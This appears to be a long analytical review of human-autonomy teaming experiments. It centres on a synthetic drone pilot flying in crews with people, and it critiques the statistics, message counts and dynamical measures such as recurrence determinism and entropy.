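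Speech recognition was a large part of the work. Existing systems had word error rates as high as 108% on Singaporean-accented aviation speech (the rate can exceed 100% because software may insert words nobody said). Chew and colleagues reduced the rate to 23%, still almost one error for every four words. Cooke's group avoided this problem by using chat. The simulated pilot also has a simpler role than the drone pilot. It mostly carries out instructions and repeats them back, whereas the drone pilot has to reconcile the needs of two teammates.

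In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had sixty people each fly one aircraft in a simulated search for hostile targets while a rule-based AI agent flew another. Participants directed the agent with buttons instead of language, for instance to tell it which part of the map to search. The participants, more than the agent, had to understand their partner. Those who had read a six-page description of the agent, or had practiced with it, developed sophisticated joint strategies faster than those who had done neither. But those who had read the description also became more cautious, which kept them from high scores.

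Language models have also helped pairs of people without taking a role of their own. *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 40 pairs searched for information together, using language-model assistants for some tasks and more conventional search tools for others. The assistants made the work feel less demanding and helped partners share information and keep track of each other, but waiting for answers and clarifying questions could use up the time saved. This would matter more in the drone task, where delays over a target lower the crew's score.

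### Knowing what a teammate needs, and when

*When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing when a language-model partner should speak. In an escape room, 28 pairs of people solved puzzles with a humanoid robot that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The robot could look up facts about the room that its partners lacked, such as the name of their absent supervisor's favorite book, but the partners could also get the important facts in other ways. For half the pairs, the robot passed on scheduled hints but otherwise spoke only when someone said its name. For the rest, it responded to everything anyone said and offered help after 90 seconds without an interaction.

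The talkative robot averaged 98 interactions per session, and the quiet one averaged 29. Ten of the 14 pairs with the talkative robot solved all the puzzles, compared with 13 of the 14 with the quiet one. Vitry and colleagues report a p value of 0.077 for this difference, but that figure matches a test that counts all 56 people separately. Partners succeeded or failed together, and the same test on the 28 pairs gives about 0.33, so the evidence that the extra talking did harm is weak. The experiment also did not test good timing, because neither version of the robot timed its interactions to the pair's needs.

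In the drone task, the aircraft's movement limits how long the pilot and photographer have to exchange messages. An aircraft flying at 200 knots, five nautical miles from the edge of a target's effective radius, will reach that edge in 90 seconds. If climbing to the photographer's preferred altitude takes a minute, only 30 seconds remain for the pilot to ask about the altitude and the photographer to answer. At the chat delays that Cooke and Myers measured, opening the two messages would take about 20 of those seconds, leaving 10 for typing them, so the pilot has to ask almost immediately.

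A language model given the task manual could explain why the photographer needs to agree on an altitude early. But if the software runs the model only when a message arrives, the model will not bring this up while everyone is silent. A developer could fix this fairly easily by having the software calculate the time to each target and prompt the model to ask. It is harder to judge whether the photographer is still busy with the previous picture, already has the information, or would be better off without another message. The synthetic pilot can't see the photographer's screen, so it would have to infer this from earlier messages, reply delays and the progress of the mission.

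Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble combining information spread across a team. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 65 problems in which each member of a group of models held only part of the information. Leading models at the time failed to combine the parts, and their failures resembled human ones. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark tested groups made up only of models, not crews that include people. But the models tested already wrote fluently, so fluent language was not enough for them to pool their information.

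## What happened when the synthetic pilot flew with two people

Cooke's group put the finished agent into crews with two people and compared these crews with all-human ones. The agent piloted ten synthetic crews, a participant who had learned the role that day piloted each of ten novice crews, and a trained experimenter piloted ten expert-pilot crews. The experimenter followed a script of questions meant to get information to the right person before each target. The navigator and photographer were newcomers in every crew. The 70 participants were mostly male students, with an average age of 24.

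Each crew flew five missions. The novice crews served as the baseline, and the expert-pilot crews showed how well a crew might do if the agent were an excellent teammate. Cooke and colleagues predicted that the expert-pilot crews would perform best and the synthetic crews worst.

### Level on missions, slower at targets

The expert-pilot crews did come first on every measure. Whether the synthetic crews came last depends on the measure.

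| Measure | Synthetic crews | Novice crews | Expert-pilot crews | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 | Expert-pilot crews above both others |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 | All three differ |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 | All three differ |
| Process rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 | Expert-pilot crews above both others |
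| Odds of overcoming a roadblock, relative to novice crews | 0.6 | 1 | 4.2 | Expert-pilot crews above both others |

The synthetic crews averaged 44 points more per mission than the novice crews, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the journal article on the experiment, concludes that the synthetic crews performed as well as the novice crews at the mission level. This is a little too strong, because the published averages and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval from about 20 points in the novice crews' favor to about 110 in the synthetic crews' favor. The agent is therefore unlikely to have lowered the mission score by much, contrary to the prediction, but the two kinds of crew may not have been equal. With ten crews in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about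 90 points or more, over a third of the novice crews' average.

The expert-pilot crews improved between the first and fourth missions, the novice crews stayed about level, and the synthetic crews got worse between the first and fifth missions. These trends are tentative because the three groups' changes over time did not differ significantly (p = 0.17).

The synthetic crews did clearly worse at the targets than the other crews. They lost an average of 180 of the 1,000 points available per target, compared with 134 for the novice crews and 61 for the expert-pilot crews. The 46-point gap between synthetic and novice crews could mean 46 extra seconds per target, about one more failed photograph for every four targets, or a mixture of the two.

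A crew can be slow at targets and still score reasonably well on a mission, because the mission score also counts other waypoints and time spent under alarms and warnings. Cooke and colleagues do not break the mission score into these parts, so it isn't clear which of them offset the synthetic crews' slowness at targets.

The expert-pilot crews' odds of overcoming a roadblock (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the synthetic crews. If the expert-pilot crews had overcome eight roadblocks out of ten, for example, the novice crews would have overcome about five and the synthetic crews fewer than four. The difference between the synthetic and novice crews was again not significant (p = 0.19). Both groups also met fewer roadblocks than the expert-pilot crews, which left less data for comparing them.

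### From 889 with programs to 608 with people

The agent's own score fell furthest, from an average of 889 in its 120 test runs with simple programs to 608 with people.

The agent's breakdowns don't explain a drop this large. Even if it had scored zero in the four missions in which it stopped responding and 889 in the other 46, its average would have been 818. The researchers actually treated the scores from those four missions as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates.

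This choice favors the agent, since a real crew would have to cope with a pilot that went silent. Even so, if the estimates were close to the agent's usual results, scoring those missions as zero would lower the synthetic crews' mission average from 293 to about 270, still above the novice crews' 249.

The pilot's individual score more likely fell because it depends partly on teammates. Unlike the simple programs, people forget details, misspell names and send information in an unexpected order. The agent did not always understand them, even with message templates.

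The agent's scores were also about three times as variable as the novice pilots', with a standard deviation of 289 against 95. This suggests that some flights went about as well as the test runs and others went very badly. The agent's scores fell between the first and fourth missions while the novices' rose, a significant difference in trends. Because software doesn't get tired, the decline must have had another cause, perhaps a change in the messages the agent was getting or in its technical condition.

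The fall fits the researchers' prediction that the agent would do better on its own than as a teammate. But it would also fit an agent whose main problem was English. An agent that misreads the navigator's message fails at language before its teamwork is tested, and the pilot's score doesn't separate language failures from teamwork failures.

### An agent that waited to be asked

Cooke's own explanation concerns teamwork. The agent could ask for what it needed, but it did not anticipate what its teammates needed.

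Suppose the aircraft is approaching a target and the navigator has left out the speed limits. The agent asks for them because it can't set the airspeed without them. It doesn't ask the photographer what altitude would suit the camera, since it has little information about the photographer's job. When the aircraft arrives, the photographer finds that it is too low and asks for a climb. The agent changes the altitude, and the photographer has to wait for the aircraft to level off. All this happens inside the target area, where the team loses a point every second.

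After a few such targets, the people have learned that the pilot gives information only on request. Cooke told ASU News (2019) that the human members then stop volunteering information too, and it becomes "everybody for themselves". Cooke also said that the crew functioned fairly well as long as nothing went wrong. The target scores suggest a wider problem, because the synthetic crews were slower across targets in general.

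The message counts are the best available test of this account. *The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2016) summarizes them as showing more pulling than pushing of information, with little change over time. The counts that Cooke and colleagues report don't match that summary.

| Average messages per mission | Synthetic crews | Novice crews | Expert-pilot crews |
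|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Inquiries, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The synthetic crews sent the fewest status updates, as the explanation predicts, but they also made the fewest inquiries. Their updates outnumbered their inquiries by more than two to one. They repeated requests more often than the novice crews did, but only by about one request every four missions.

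The novice crews asked about half as many questions in the last mission as in the first, presumably because members had learned to send information before anyone asked for it. The synthetic crews' inquiries did not fall, and Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that these crews' coordination never matured. That reading is reasonable, although a crew that starts with five or six inquiries has much less room to improve than one that starts with 14.

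So the counts fit quiet crews better than crews that kept asking the pilot for information. The agent's message templates may explain some of the quiet, because they had the navigator put everything about a waypoint into one message. If the novice crews were free to send the same information in several short messages, their counts would have been higher even with identical teamwork.

The counts also don't test the last step of the explanation, that people gave up volunteering information, because the published averages combine the whole crew. To test it, the researchers would need to separate the human members' updates from the agent's and check whether the human ones declined from mission to mission.

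The process ratings were almost the same for the synthetic and novice crews. The two kinds of crew may have coordinated about equally well, but the two raters' agreement was only fair, so the ratings may instead have been too rough to pick up a difference. The message counts are more reliable, but Cooke and colleagues tested eight kinds of message and reported only the significant differences. With that many tests, a few significant differences may turn up by chance.

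*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review about remotely operated ships, gives the same explanation with fewer reservations. It attributes weaker situation awareness in human-autonomy teams to the agents' lack of anticipation and coordination, especially when something unexpected happens. There is a good theoretical case for this. In *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) treat such awareness as dependent on information arriving in time, and an agent that waits for questions will often provide it too late. But although the synthetic crews in the 30-crew experiment did worse than the novices on roadblocks, the difference could have been due to chance.

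The agent's failure to anticipate is probably still part of the problem, mainly because its design gave it so little information to act on in advance. At least two more mundane causes could also have slowed the crews at targets. The agent could not read a message and adjust the controls at the same time, and its teammates had to spell everything out for it. An experiment could begin to separate these causes by giving novice crews the same writing instructions, or by having the agent ask a few well-timed questions and changing nothing else.

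### The expert who asked the most questions

The expert-pilot crews were close to that second experiment, with a person in place of the agent. They made the most inquiries in both the first and last missions and had the best scores on every measure, which suggests that asking questions is not in itself a sign of poor teamwork.

The pilots differed in when they asked questions and why. A novice photographer doesn't know at first that the altitude has to be settled before the aircraft reaches the target. An expert pilot who asks about it on the way there gets the answer in time to climb. The question also shows the photographer what the pilot needs and when, so by the third or fourth target, the photographer may send the altitude without being asked. Inquiries in the expert-pilot crews fell by almost a third over the five missions, and these crews sent more status updates than any others.

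The researchers came to use the term "entrainment" for this drift of a crew's habits toward those of one member. By their account, the expert's teammates learned to send information early, while the agent's teammates picked up its passivity. This would help explain why changing only the pilot affected so much of the crew's behavior, even though the other two members were always similar beginners.

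Cooke and colleagues describe what happened in the expert-pilot crews as implicit training and suggest that a synthetic teammate could provide it. The idea is attractive because much of what the expert did followed a script, and writing such a script is far easier than building an agent that can work out for itself what a photographer needs. To ask for an altitude two minutes before each target, an agent would need to know where the aircraft was, what information was still missing and how to understand the reply, but it would not need a deep understanding of photography.

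The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the questions. The expert also flew better than the novices, scoring 854 against 765, and may have understood badly worded messages that would have confused a beginner. Better flying alone would reduce alarms and get the aircraft to the target at the right speed. The raters were experimenters and presumably knew when a colleague was the pilot, which may have made their process ratings more generous. Generous rating can't explain the expert-pilot crews' higher target scores, which are based on time and photographs.

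The researchers also didn't test whether the crew kept sending information early after the expert left. A study could test this by having the expert fly three missions and then having a novice take over. If the navigator and photographer still sent information early, they would have learned something about teamwork, whereas if they stopped, they had been relying on the expert's prompts. Those prompts would still be useful from a permanent teammate, but much less useful in training, which is supposed to make people better at working without the coach.

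Cooke's group later developed the idea into coordination training, in which one member demonstrates timely exchange of information for the rest. Johnson, Demir and colleagues found that such training may change how members of a human-autonomy team communicate, but said the extent of the effect needed further study. Other work linked the training to better performance when parts of the system failed. The coaching idea therefore has support beyond one experiment, but a person first showed the benefit, and the synthetic pilot as built could not have done the same job.

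### A task where agents raised the score

Agents looked much better in an emergency-response game called NeoCITIES. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) used the game to compare teams of three people, two people and one agent, one person and two agents, and three agents, with ten teams of each kind. The 60 human players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor marketplace, and each received $3 for a 40-minute session.

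The players run the fire, police and hazardous-materials services of a fictional city. Each has three units to dispatch, such as a squad car or a chemical truck. Some emergencies need only one unit, but a tanker collision needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Some also require the units to arrive in a particular order. Teams score more for responding quickly and correctly, and an emergency expires if they take too long. Each team played five rounds of five minutes.

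The agents had learned the game by trial and error (reinforcement learning), earning reward for moving a unit closer to an emergency that needed it. McNeese and colleagues trained a single model over 200,000 simulated rounds to play all three roles, with copies of itself as partners. The agents could not chat, so people on mixed teams had to work without messages from them.

The mixed teams scored about twice as much as the all-human teams, and the all-agent teams scored highest. Mixed teams with one agent scored almost the same as those with two, about 17% below the all-agent teams. On a measure of whether the right units arrived together and in the right order, the mixed teams did about as well as the all-agent teams, and the all-human teams again did worst.

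People rated the mixed teams lower than the all-human teams, even though the mixed teams achieved high scores in the game. After playing, they answered questions about trust, shared knowledge and how well teammates listened and understood their roles. On a scale from 0 to 100, all-human teams averaged 75 and both kinds of mixed team averaged about 43. Some of this gap was inevitable because players had to rate whether their teammates consistently showed effective listening skills, and the agents couldn't receive messages at all.

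McNeese and colleagues also found that players who reported more team interaction tended to be on lower-scoring teams. But the analysis combined all-human teams with mixed teams, and the mixed teams talked less and scored higher. The agents could account for both differences, so the correlation does not show that talking lowers scores.

Scores jumped when one agent replaced a person, but a second agent added almost nothing. If the agents helped only by doing their own jobs faster than people, each replacement should have raised the scores. McNeese and colleagues suggest that people followed the agent's lead. This is plausible because each emergency had a card on the screen showing which required units had arrived. An agent that dispatched its truck at once would have drawn attention to an emergency that the others had overlooked. The team still had to wait for its slowest member, who was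 probably a person whether the team included one person or two.

The human players were a weak comparison, though. They had read a page of instructions and watched some short videos, and the teams did not improve significantly over the five rounds. Practiced dispatchers might have done far better, both as an all-human team and alongside an agent.

### Why the two tasks disagree

In NeoCITIES, everyone could see cards that listed the units required for each emergency, showed which had arrived and counted down the remaining time. When an agent dispatched the right unit, its teammates could see all they needed to know without a message. In the drone task, each member holds only part of the information the team needs and has to send it in messages, so an agent's silence does much more harm than in NeoCITIES.

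The agents also differed in skill. The NeoCITIES agents were far better at their jobs than the people they replaced, while the synthetic pilot was worse than a beginner when it had to work with people. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the agent's skill.

The cooperative card game Hanabi helps to separate the two. As in the drone task, each player lacks information that the others have. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on a limited supply of hints. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play Hanabi with two partners, a learned AI model that had excelled in training at playing with unfamiliar teammates and a simpler program that followed hand-written rules. The players did not know which was which. Their teams scored no better with the learned model, and they consistently disliked it, finding it unpredictable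 and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

Results up to 2020 were usually closer to those of the drone experiment than to those of NeoCITIES. A literature review completed that year found 76 articles reporting experiments on human-autonomy teams and concluded that all-human teams almost always performed better. It also found that all-human teams sent more status updates and repeated fewer requests, and suggested that better communication might be part of the reason they did better. In one line of work, mixed teams performed better, probably because they managed their workload more efficiently.

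There was less evidence than "almost always" suggests. All four articles that the review cites for the all-human advantage come from researchers on the synthetic-pilot project, and articles from one project often analyze the same crews in different ways. In the main experiment, all-human teams outscored mixed teams only when their pilot was an expert. The drone simulation accounted for 18 of the 76 articles, so its particular demands and its agent's weaknesses strongly influenced what the field believed about mixed teams in general.

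The reviewers found more consistent results for the agents' qualities. More reliable agents led to better outcomes throughout. Giving agents more autonomy usually helped too, though in some experiments people preferred a moderate amount. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a more recent review, puts less weight on the amount of autonomy. It concludes that the effect depends on how people and AI share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether people can still follow what is going on.

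All 76 articles reported simulations, and most of the experiments paired one person with one agent, a simpler arrangement than the drone crew, where a habit can spread from one member to the others. Researchers could fairly easily test how much the division of information matters by giving every member of a drone crew the same displays. The agent could then see what the photographer needed, and the photographer could see what the agent was about to do. If the synthetic crews caught up with the novice crews at the targets, their trouble had come largely from having to pass information in messages. Otherwise, the agent's flying or its understanding of English would be the likelier cause.

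## Coordination over time and why some crews became rigid

Two crews can send the same number of messages in a mission even if one repeats the same exchange at the same pace at every target and the other varies it. Message totals don't capture this difference, so Cooke's group also studied how each crew spread its messages over the mission. The researchers concluded that the synthetic crews had become rigid: they kept to one pattern of communication even when events required a different one.

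The researchers treated a crew as a dynamical system, one whose next state depends on its present state. This fits the drone task well enough, since whether the pilot asks about altitude depends on what the navigator has just sent, and the answer affects what the photographer does a minute later. Many such systems have an attractor, a pattern they fall into and tend to return to after a disturbance.

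### Stable, unstable and metastable crews

A stable crew has a strong attractor, so it soon returns to its usual exchange after an interruption. This is efficient on routine targets but may do harm when an experimenter adds a target that isn't on the route. An unstable crew has no settled pattern, so its members have to work out at each target who tells whom what. A metastable crew has a pattern but can leave it when something changes, and then settle again.

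*Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* compares metastability to balancing a rod upright in the hand. The rod stays up only because the hand keeps making small, irregular movements. By analogy, a crew may need some irregularity in its messages to keep its results steady.

The theory predicts that crews with moderately stable coordination will perform best, but an older result from the same line of research doesn't obviously fit. In *Team coordination dynamics*, all-human crews returned for a second session, some with the same teammates and some with new ones. The crews with new teammates had more stable coordination, and more stable crews overcame more roadblocks. This could still be consistent with the theory if all the crews were below the level of stability at which performance peaks, so that extra stability helped. But almost any result could be made to fit by moving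 the peak, so the prediction is of little use unless researchers say in advance where the peak lies.

### From a message log to a percentage

The group's main tool was joint recurrence analysis, a way to find stretches of a mission that repeat earlier ones. Researchers divide the mission into minutes and give each member a 1 for any minute in which they sent a message and a 0 otherwise. The three codes together are the crew's state in that minute. Here is an invented log of eight minutes.

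| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next step is to compare every minute with every later one, which makes 28 pairs. A pair is recurrent if all three members have the same code in both minutes. Minutes 1 and 4 match because only the navigator sent a message in each. Minutes 2 and 6 don't match, because the photographer sent a message in both but the pilot sent one only in minute 2. (Formally, each member has a separate grid of matches, and the joint grid is their product, so one mismatch makes the product zero.) Five pairs are recurrent: 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 7, 3 and 8, and 7 and 8.

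Each recurrent pair becomes a point on a grid, with the earlier minute on the horizontal axis and the later minute on the vertical axis. The point for minutes 2 and 5 is one step right and one step up from the point for minutes 1 and 4, so the two points form a short diagonal line. This line shows that the sequence in minutes 1 and 2 happened again in minutes 4 and 5. Longer repeated sequences make longer diagonal lines, while an isolated point shows only that one minute resembled another.

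Determinism is the share of recurrent points that lie on diagonal lines:

DET = Σ l·P(l) for l ≥ l_min ÷ Σ l·P(l) for l ≥ 1

Here P(l) is the number of diagonal lines of length l, and l_min is the shortest length that counts as a line, usually 2. The log has one line of length 2 and three isolated points, so determinism is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%.

The method is simple and needs no human raters, but it ignores the content of messages, so a typed "ok" counts as much as a full set of altitude limits. It also can't show the order of events within a minute. A crew with 12 targets in 40 minutes spends just over three minutes on each, so the navigator's information and the negotiation that should follow it may well fall within the same minute.

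### Three kinds of crew

*Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) applied dynamical measures to crews with a synthetic, novice or expert pilot. The synthetic crews were rigid, the novice crews unstable and the expert-pilot crews metastable. Performance and team situation awareness had a curved relationship with stability, and both were best in crews that were metastable and flexible. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* illustrates the pattern with one crew of each kind. Determinism was 52% for the synthetic crew, 47% for the expert-pilot crew and 34% for the novice crew.

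Entrainment is a plausible explanation for this order. When one crew member doesn't adapt, the others have to, and the whole crew's behavior comes to depend on that member's habits. With the passive agent, that would mean sparse, repetitive communication, whereas the expert used scripted questions to get the information needed for the next target. In the novice crews, all three members were beginners who kept adjusting to one another.

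People don't always pick up an agent's habits, however. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that teams with an AI member communicated less than all-human teams, even though the agent talked more than its human teammates. Copying the agent should have made people more talkative, so something else must have made them quieter, such as doubt that talking to the agent would achieve anything.

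The curve linking stability to performance is also weaker evidence than it looks. The expert-pilot crews were in the middle on stability, but they also had the best pilot, so a curve drawn through all 30 crews would peak in the middle even if stability had no effect on performance. It would be better to compare crews within one group, for example by checking whether the novice crews nearest the middle on stability did better than the other novice crews.

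The three example crews also cannot represent all thirty, because crews of the same kind can evidently differ about as much as the examples chosen to represent different kinds. The same review reports 46% determinism for an all-human crew from an earlier experiment, also made up of three beginners using chat. That is 12 percentage points higher than the novice crew in the main experiment, close to the 13-point gap between the novice and expert-pilot examples.

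Determinism also depends on the task. In *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, teams that included a drone operator talked in more repetitive patterns when fog reduced visibility, even though nobody had replaced a teammate or changed anyone's skill. A determinism value of 50% therefore has no fixed meaning, and "rigid" can only mean more repetitive than other crews doing the same task under the same conditions.

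### How silence becomes rigidity

Any two minutes in which nobody sends a message count as a match. Suppose that in a second invented crew, the navigator sends a message in minute 1, the pilot and photographer in minute 2, the photographer alone in minute 3, all three in minute 4, and nobody in the remaining four minutes. This crew never repeats a pattern of messages, but its four silent minutes produce six recurrent pairs, five of them on diagonal lines. Its determinism is therefore 83%, about double that of the first crew, which did repeat a sequence and whose log contains the same number of 1s.

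This also happened in the real data. In the example synthetic crew, the stretches of high determinism tended to be those when all three members were silent, as they were between minutes 30 and 35. Silence may be a sign of trouble, particularly if the pilot is waiting for information that nobody has sent, or it may mean that the crew has agreed on everything and is flying to the next target. Determinism is the same in both cases, and it would also be 100% if every member sent messages every minute.

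A quiet pilot can raise determinism even if the other two members behave as before. A pilot who sends messages in half the minutes, at random, has matching codes in 50% of pairs of minutes. For a pilot who sends them in one minute out of ten, the proportion is 82%. Because the joint grid is the product of the members' grids, the second pilot's crew would have about 1.6 times as many recurrent points, assuming that the members' messages were independent. With more recurrent points, more diagonal lines form, some of them by chance. High determinism in a synthetic crew is therefore poor evidence that the agent changed its teammates' behavior. To test for such a change, researchers would need to calculate determinism for the navigator and photographer alone and see whether it rose from mission to mission.

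A crew from the group's third experiment shows how much determinism can arise by chance. In that experiment, an experimenter imitated the agent, and the crews had to deal with equipment and agent failures. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for a crew that recovered from every failure, 36% of the possible points were recurrent and 56% of those recurrent points fell on diagonal lines, which is the crew's determinism. Shuffling that crew's 40 minutes into random order would give any recurrent point a 36% chance of a match at each of its two diagonal neighbors. The chance of no match on either side would be 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%, which leaves 59% of points on lines. Points at the ends of diagonals have only one neighbor, which lowers the figure to about 57%, close to the reported 56%.

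The second crew recovered from only one kind of failure. It had 31% recurrent points and determinism of 51%, and the same calculation gives about 50% for a shuffled mission. In both cases, the reported determinism is almost exactly what chance would produce, provided that the shortest line counted was two points. The figures measure how often a crew's states recurred, which depends heavily on how much the members wrote, and give almost no information about the order in which they recurred. Two crews are too few to show whether this is true of the rest, but comparing every crew with shuffled data would be quick.

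These appear to be the same two crews that the 2019 review used as examples, since the descriptions of what went wrong agree in detail. The review reports determinism of 48% for the successful crew and 54% for the unsuccessful one. It calls the successful crew "more rigid", although by its own definition a higher percentage means more repetition. In the 2021 article, the successful crew has the higher percentage, which fits that wording. A misprint or a change in the calculation could explain the reversal. But the crews differed by about five points in both versions, and the direction of the difference changed, so it can't support a conclusion about rigidity and success.

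The 2021 article also tests the idea on all 22 crews of that experiment. Recovery from failed displays was best at moderate determinism, as the theory predicts. Recovery from the agent's own failures improved as determinism rose, with no peak in the middle, although Demir and colleagues later say that moderate predictability was needed for both. The analysis used 88 observations, apparently one for each of the two human members of each crew in each of two sessions, but determinism and recovery are properties of the whole crew. Counting each crew once per session leaves 44 observations. The model for failed displays would then have a p value of about 0.2, while the model for agent failures would still be significant, at about 0.01.

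### Reorganizing after a disturbance

Rigidity is really a claim about what a crew does when something changes, and determinism averaged over a whole mission doesn't examine that moment. A second set of studies does, using entropy, which measures how many different states a system passes through in a given time and how evenly it divides its time among them:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

p is the share of time spent in each state. A crew that stays in one state for a two-minute window has an entropy of 0. If it divides the window equally between two states, the entropy is 1, and with four states it is 2. Order makes no difference, so a crew that alternates between two states every second scores the same as one that switches once, halfway through. Moving the window forward one second at a time and repeating the calculation gives a running record, which rises when the crew's activity becomes more varied.

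The law of requisite variety, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is the theoretical reason to look for such a rise. It holds that a controller must be able to vary its responses at least as much as its environment demands. For example, a crew with only one way of getting an altitude to the pilot cannot cope when that way fails.

The researchers measured entropy separately for communication, the controls and the aircraft, and for all three together. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues applied this approach to the three-condition experiment and found that the synthetic crews reorganized least as conditions changed. The novice crews changed their use of the controls and the aircraft's movements more, but not their communication. The expert-pilot crews reorganized more in all three respects and overcame more roadblocks.

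This result, from a measure that doesn't depend on repeated sequences, supports the description of the synthetic crews as rigid. It doesn't support the idea that a moderate level of predictability is best, because the expert-pilot crews had the most reorganization, and the novice crews, which were the least predictable according to determinism, did not stand out for variety in their messages. Low message volume may again explain part of the result, since a crew that sends few messages has few communication states to move between.

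Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, used the same method to trace what happened around four unplanned failures of the agent. Nobody had designed these failures to suit the measure, which makes them valuable, but four are enough only for illustration. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, studied many more failures from two later experiments with 22 and 30 crews. In these experiments, a person imitated the agent and the experimenters inserted the failures deliberately. Software recorded 39 signals every second: nine from the chat system, nine from the aircraft and 21 from the controls.

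In both experiments, crews reorganized more during failures than during routine flying, as Grimm and Gorman's team had predicted. The team had also predicted a larger increase in better crews but didn't find one. In the first experiment, the increase was almost the same in crews with low, medium and high scores (p = 0.92 for the difference). A crew whose pilot has started misreading messages will send more messages of different kinds whether or not they help, so a burst of variety indicates a disturbance more than a good response to it.

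How quickly a crew's entropy changed after a failure might matter more than how much it changed. Grimm and colleagues timed how long after a failure each crew's entropy first became unusually high, peaked, and stopped being unusually high. For failures of the agent, crews that got through these stages sooner had better target scores, with correlations of about −0.33 for the aircraft signals. This relationship is modest and partly circular, because target scores fall with every second spent at the target, and an aircraft that settles quickly on a new height and speed will usually leave sooner. For failed displays, several correlations were reversed, with slower crews doing slightly better.

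The timing method would give a reaction time even to a crew that barely reacted, because Grimm and colleagues set the threshold for "unusual" from the readings during the failure itself so that every failure would yield all three times. They also tested 192 correlations in the first experiment, about ten of which would be significant by chance. They found 32 significant correlations, but the three times for the same failure usually gave almost identical results, so there were far fewer separate findings. Only one of the 32 concerned communication, where a change in teamwork should be easiest to see.

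Communication mattered more in the second experiment. When a display and the agent failed together, crews whose messaging departed sooner from its expected course had better target scores (r = −0.52). This is the most encouraging result for the theory, but it is based on about two dozen crews and is one of an even larger set of comparisons.

### A fairer test

A convincing test would vary only the timing of a crew's messages. An experimenter could play the pilot in every crew and send the same questions, equally often. The experimenter would send them at a fixed interval before each target in some crews, and time them to suit what the navigator and photographer were doing in others. All the crews would face the same roadblocks. If rigid timing does harm, the fixed-interval crews should do as well as the others on routine targets but worse on the roadblocks.

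The analysis would need to cover every crew, compare each one with its own shuffled data and treat silence separately from repeated exchanges. It should also test whether determinism or entropy predicts success better than the number of messages does. Without that comparison, the dynamical measures may only reflect that synthetic crews wrote less.

*Comparing aggregated and nonlinear measures of coordinative behaviors* (2026) examines both recurrence measures and simple totals in groups giving first aid. The study coded what people did to coordinate, such as directing others or reporting the results of an action, not only whether they sent a message. This makes a repeated sequence much easier to interpret. A group that keeps acting and then reporting the result would have high determinism. The study suggests that this routine could help the group reorganize quickly when something unexpected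 happens, in which case a predictable group would not necessarily be rigid.

*Time-Dynamic Semantic-Activity Entanglement* (2026) addresses another gap with a moment-by-moment measure that combines how much people speak with how closely their meanings align in teams working in virtual reality. Such a measure could distinguish a crew discussing the next altitude from one exchanging acknowledgments. The study presents the measure as a way to describe communication and leaves its relationship to task outcomes for later work. Neither study includes an agent on the crew, so neither can show whether agents make crews rigid.

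All these measures have practical appeal because software could calculate them during a mission. *Modeling Human-Autonomy Team Coordination using Layered Dynamics* (Gorman, 2021) proposed computing entropy and determinism over a moving window and flagging when a crew's behavior departed from its usual range. With a two-minute window, a warning could come while the crew was still working on the same target. But this method would have to outperform simpler alarms. The synthetic pilot stopped responding in four of its missions, and a timer on unanswered messages would have caught the problem without any model of the crew's dynamics.

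## Shared mental models when one member is an agent

A pilot who never asks about altitude may not know that the photographer needs it settled early, or may know and still say nothing. Researchers can't tell which from a log of message times. Psychologists have two main accounts of how a team thinks, which *Cognition in crisis management teams* (2020) calls knowledge-based and interaction-based. A researcher who accepts shared mental model theory, the main knowledge-based account, would first examine what the pilot knows, while one who accepts interactive team cognition, an interaction-based account, would start with how the crew members deal with each other.

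### Knowledge and interaction

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed shared mental model theory in the early 1990s as a way to study team training. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the research, they thought each team member might have as many as four models. For the drone's photographer, these might include the following beliefs:

- Task: a usable picture needs a steady altitude.
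- Equipment: a slow shutter blurs the picture.
- Teammates: this navigator tends to forget the effective radius.
- Roles and communication: the navigator sends the limits before the pilot and photographer negotiate.

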